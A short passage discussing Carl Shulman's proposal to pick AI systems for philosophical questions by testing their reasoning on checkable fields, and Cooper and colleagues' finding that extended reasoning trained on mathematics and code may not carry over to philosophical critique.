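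Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising, is to test AI systems on questions whose answers can be checked. Developers would build several systems that reason in different ways, some relying more on intuitions and others favoring simpler theories. They would find out which does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask that system philosophical questions. The test could expose a bad method, but we can apply the result to philosophy only if good reasoning is much the same there as in the tested fields.

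Cooper and colleagues found that the models ranked highest for general ability also tended to be the best judges of philosophical critiques, which is encouraging for Shulman's plan. But when they compared the same or closely related models with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning usually made little difference, though it helped some models and harmed others. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, a system could win the contest on checkable questions partly through skills that don't help in philosophy.
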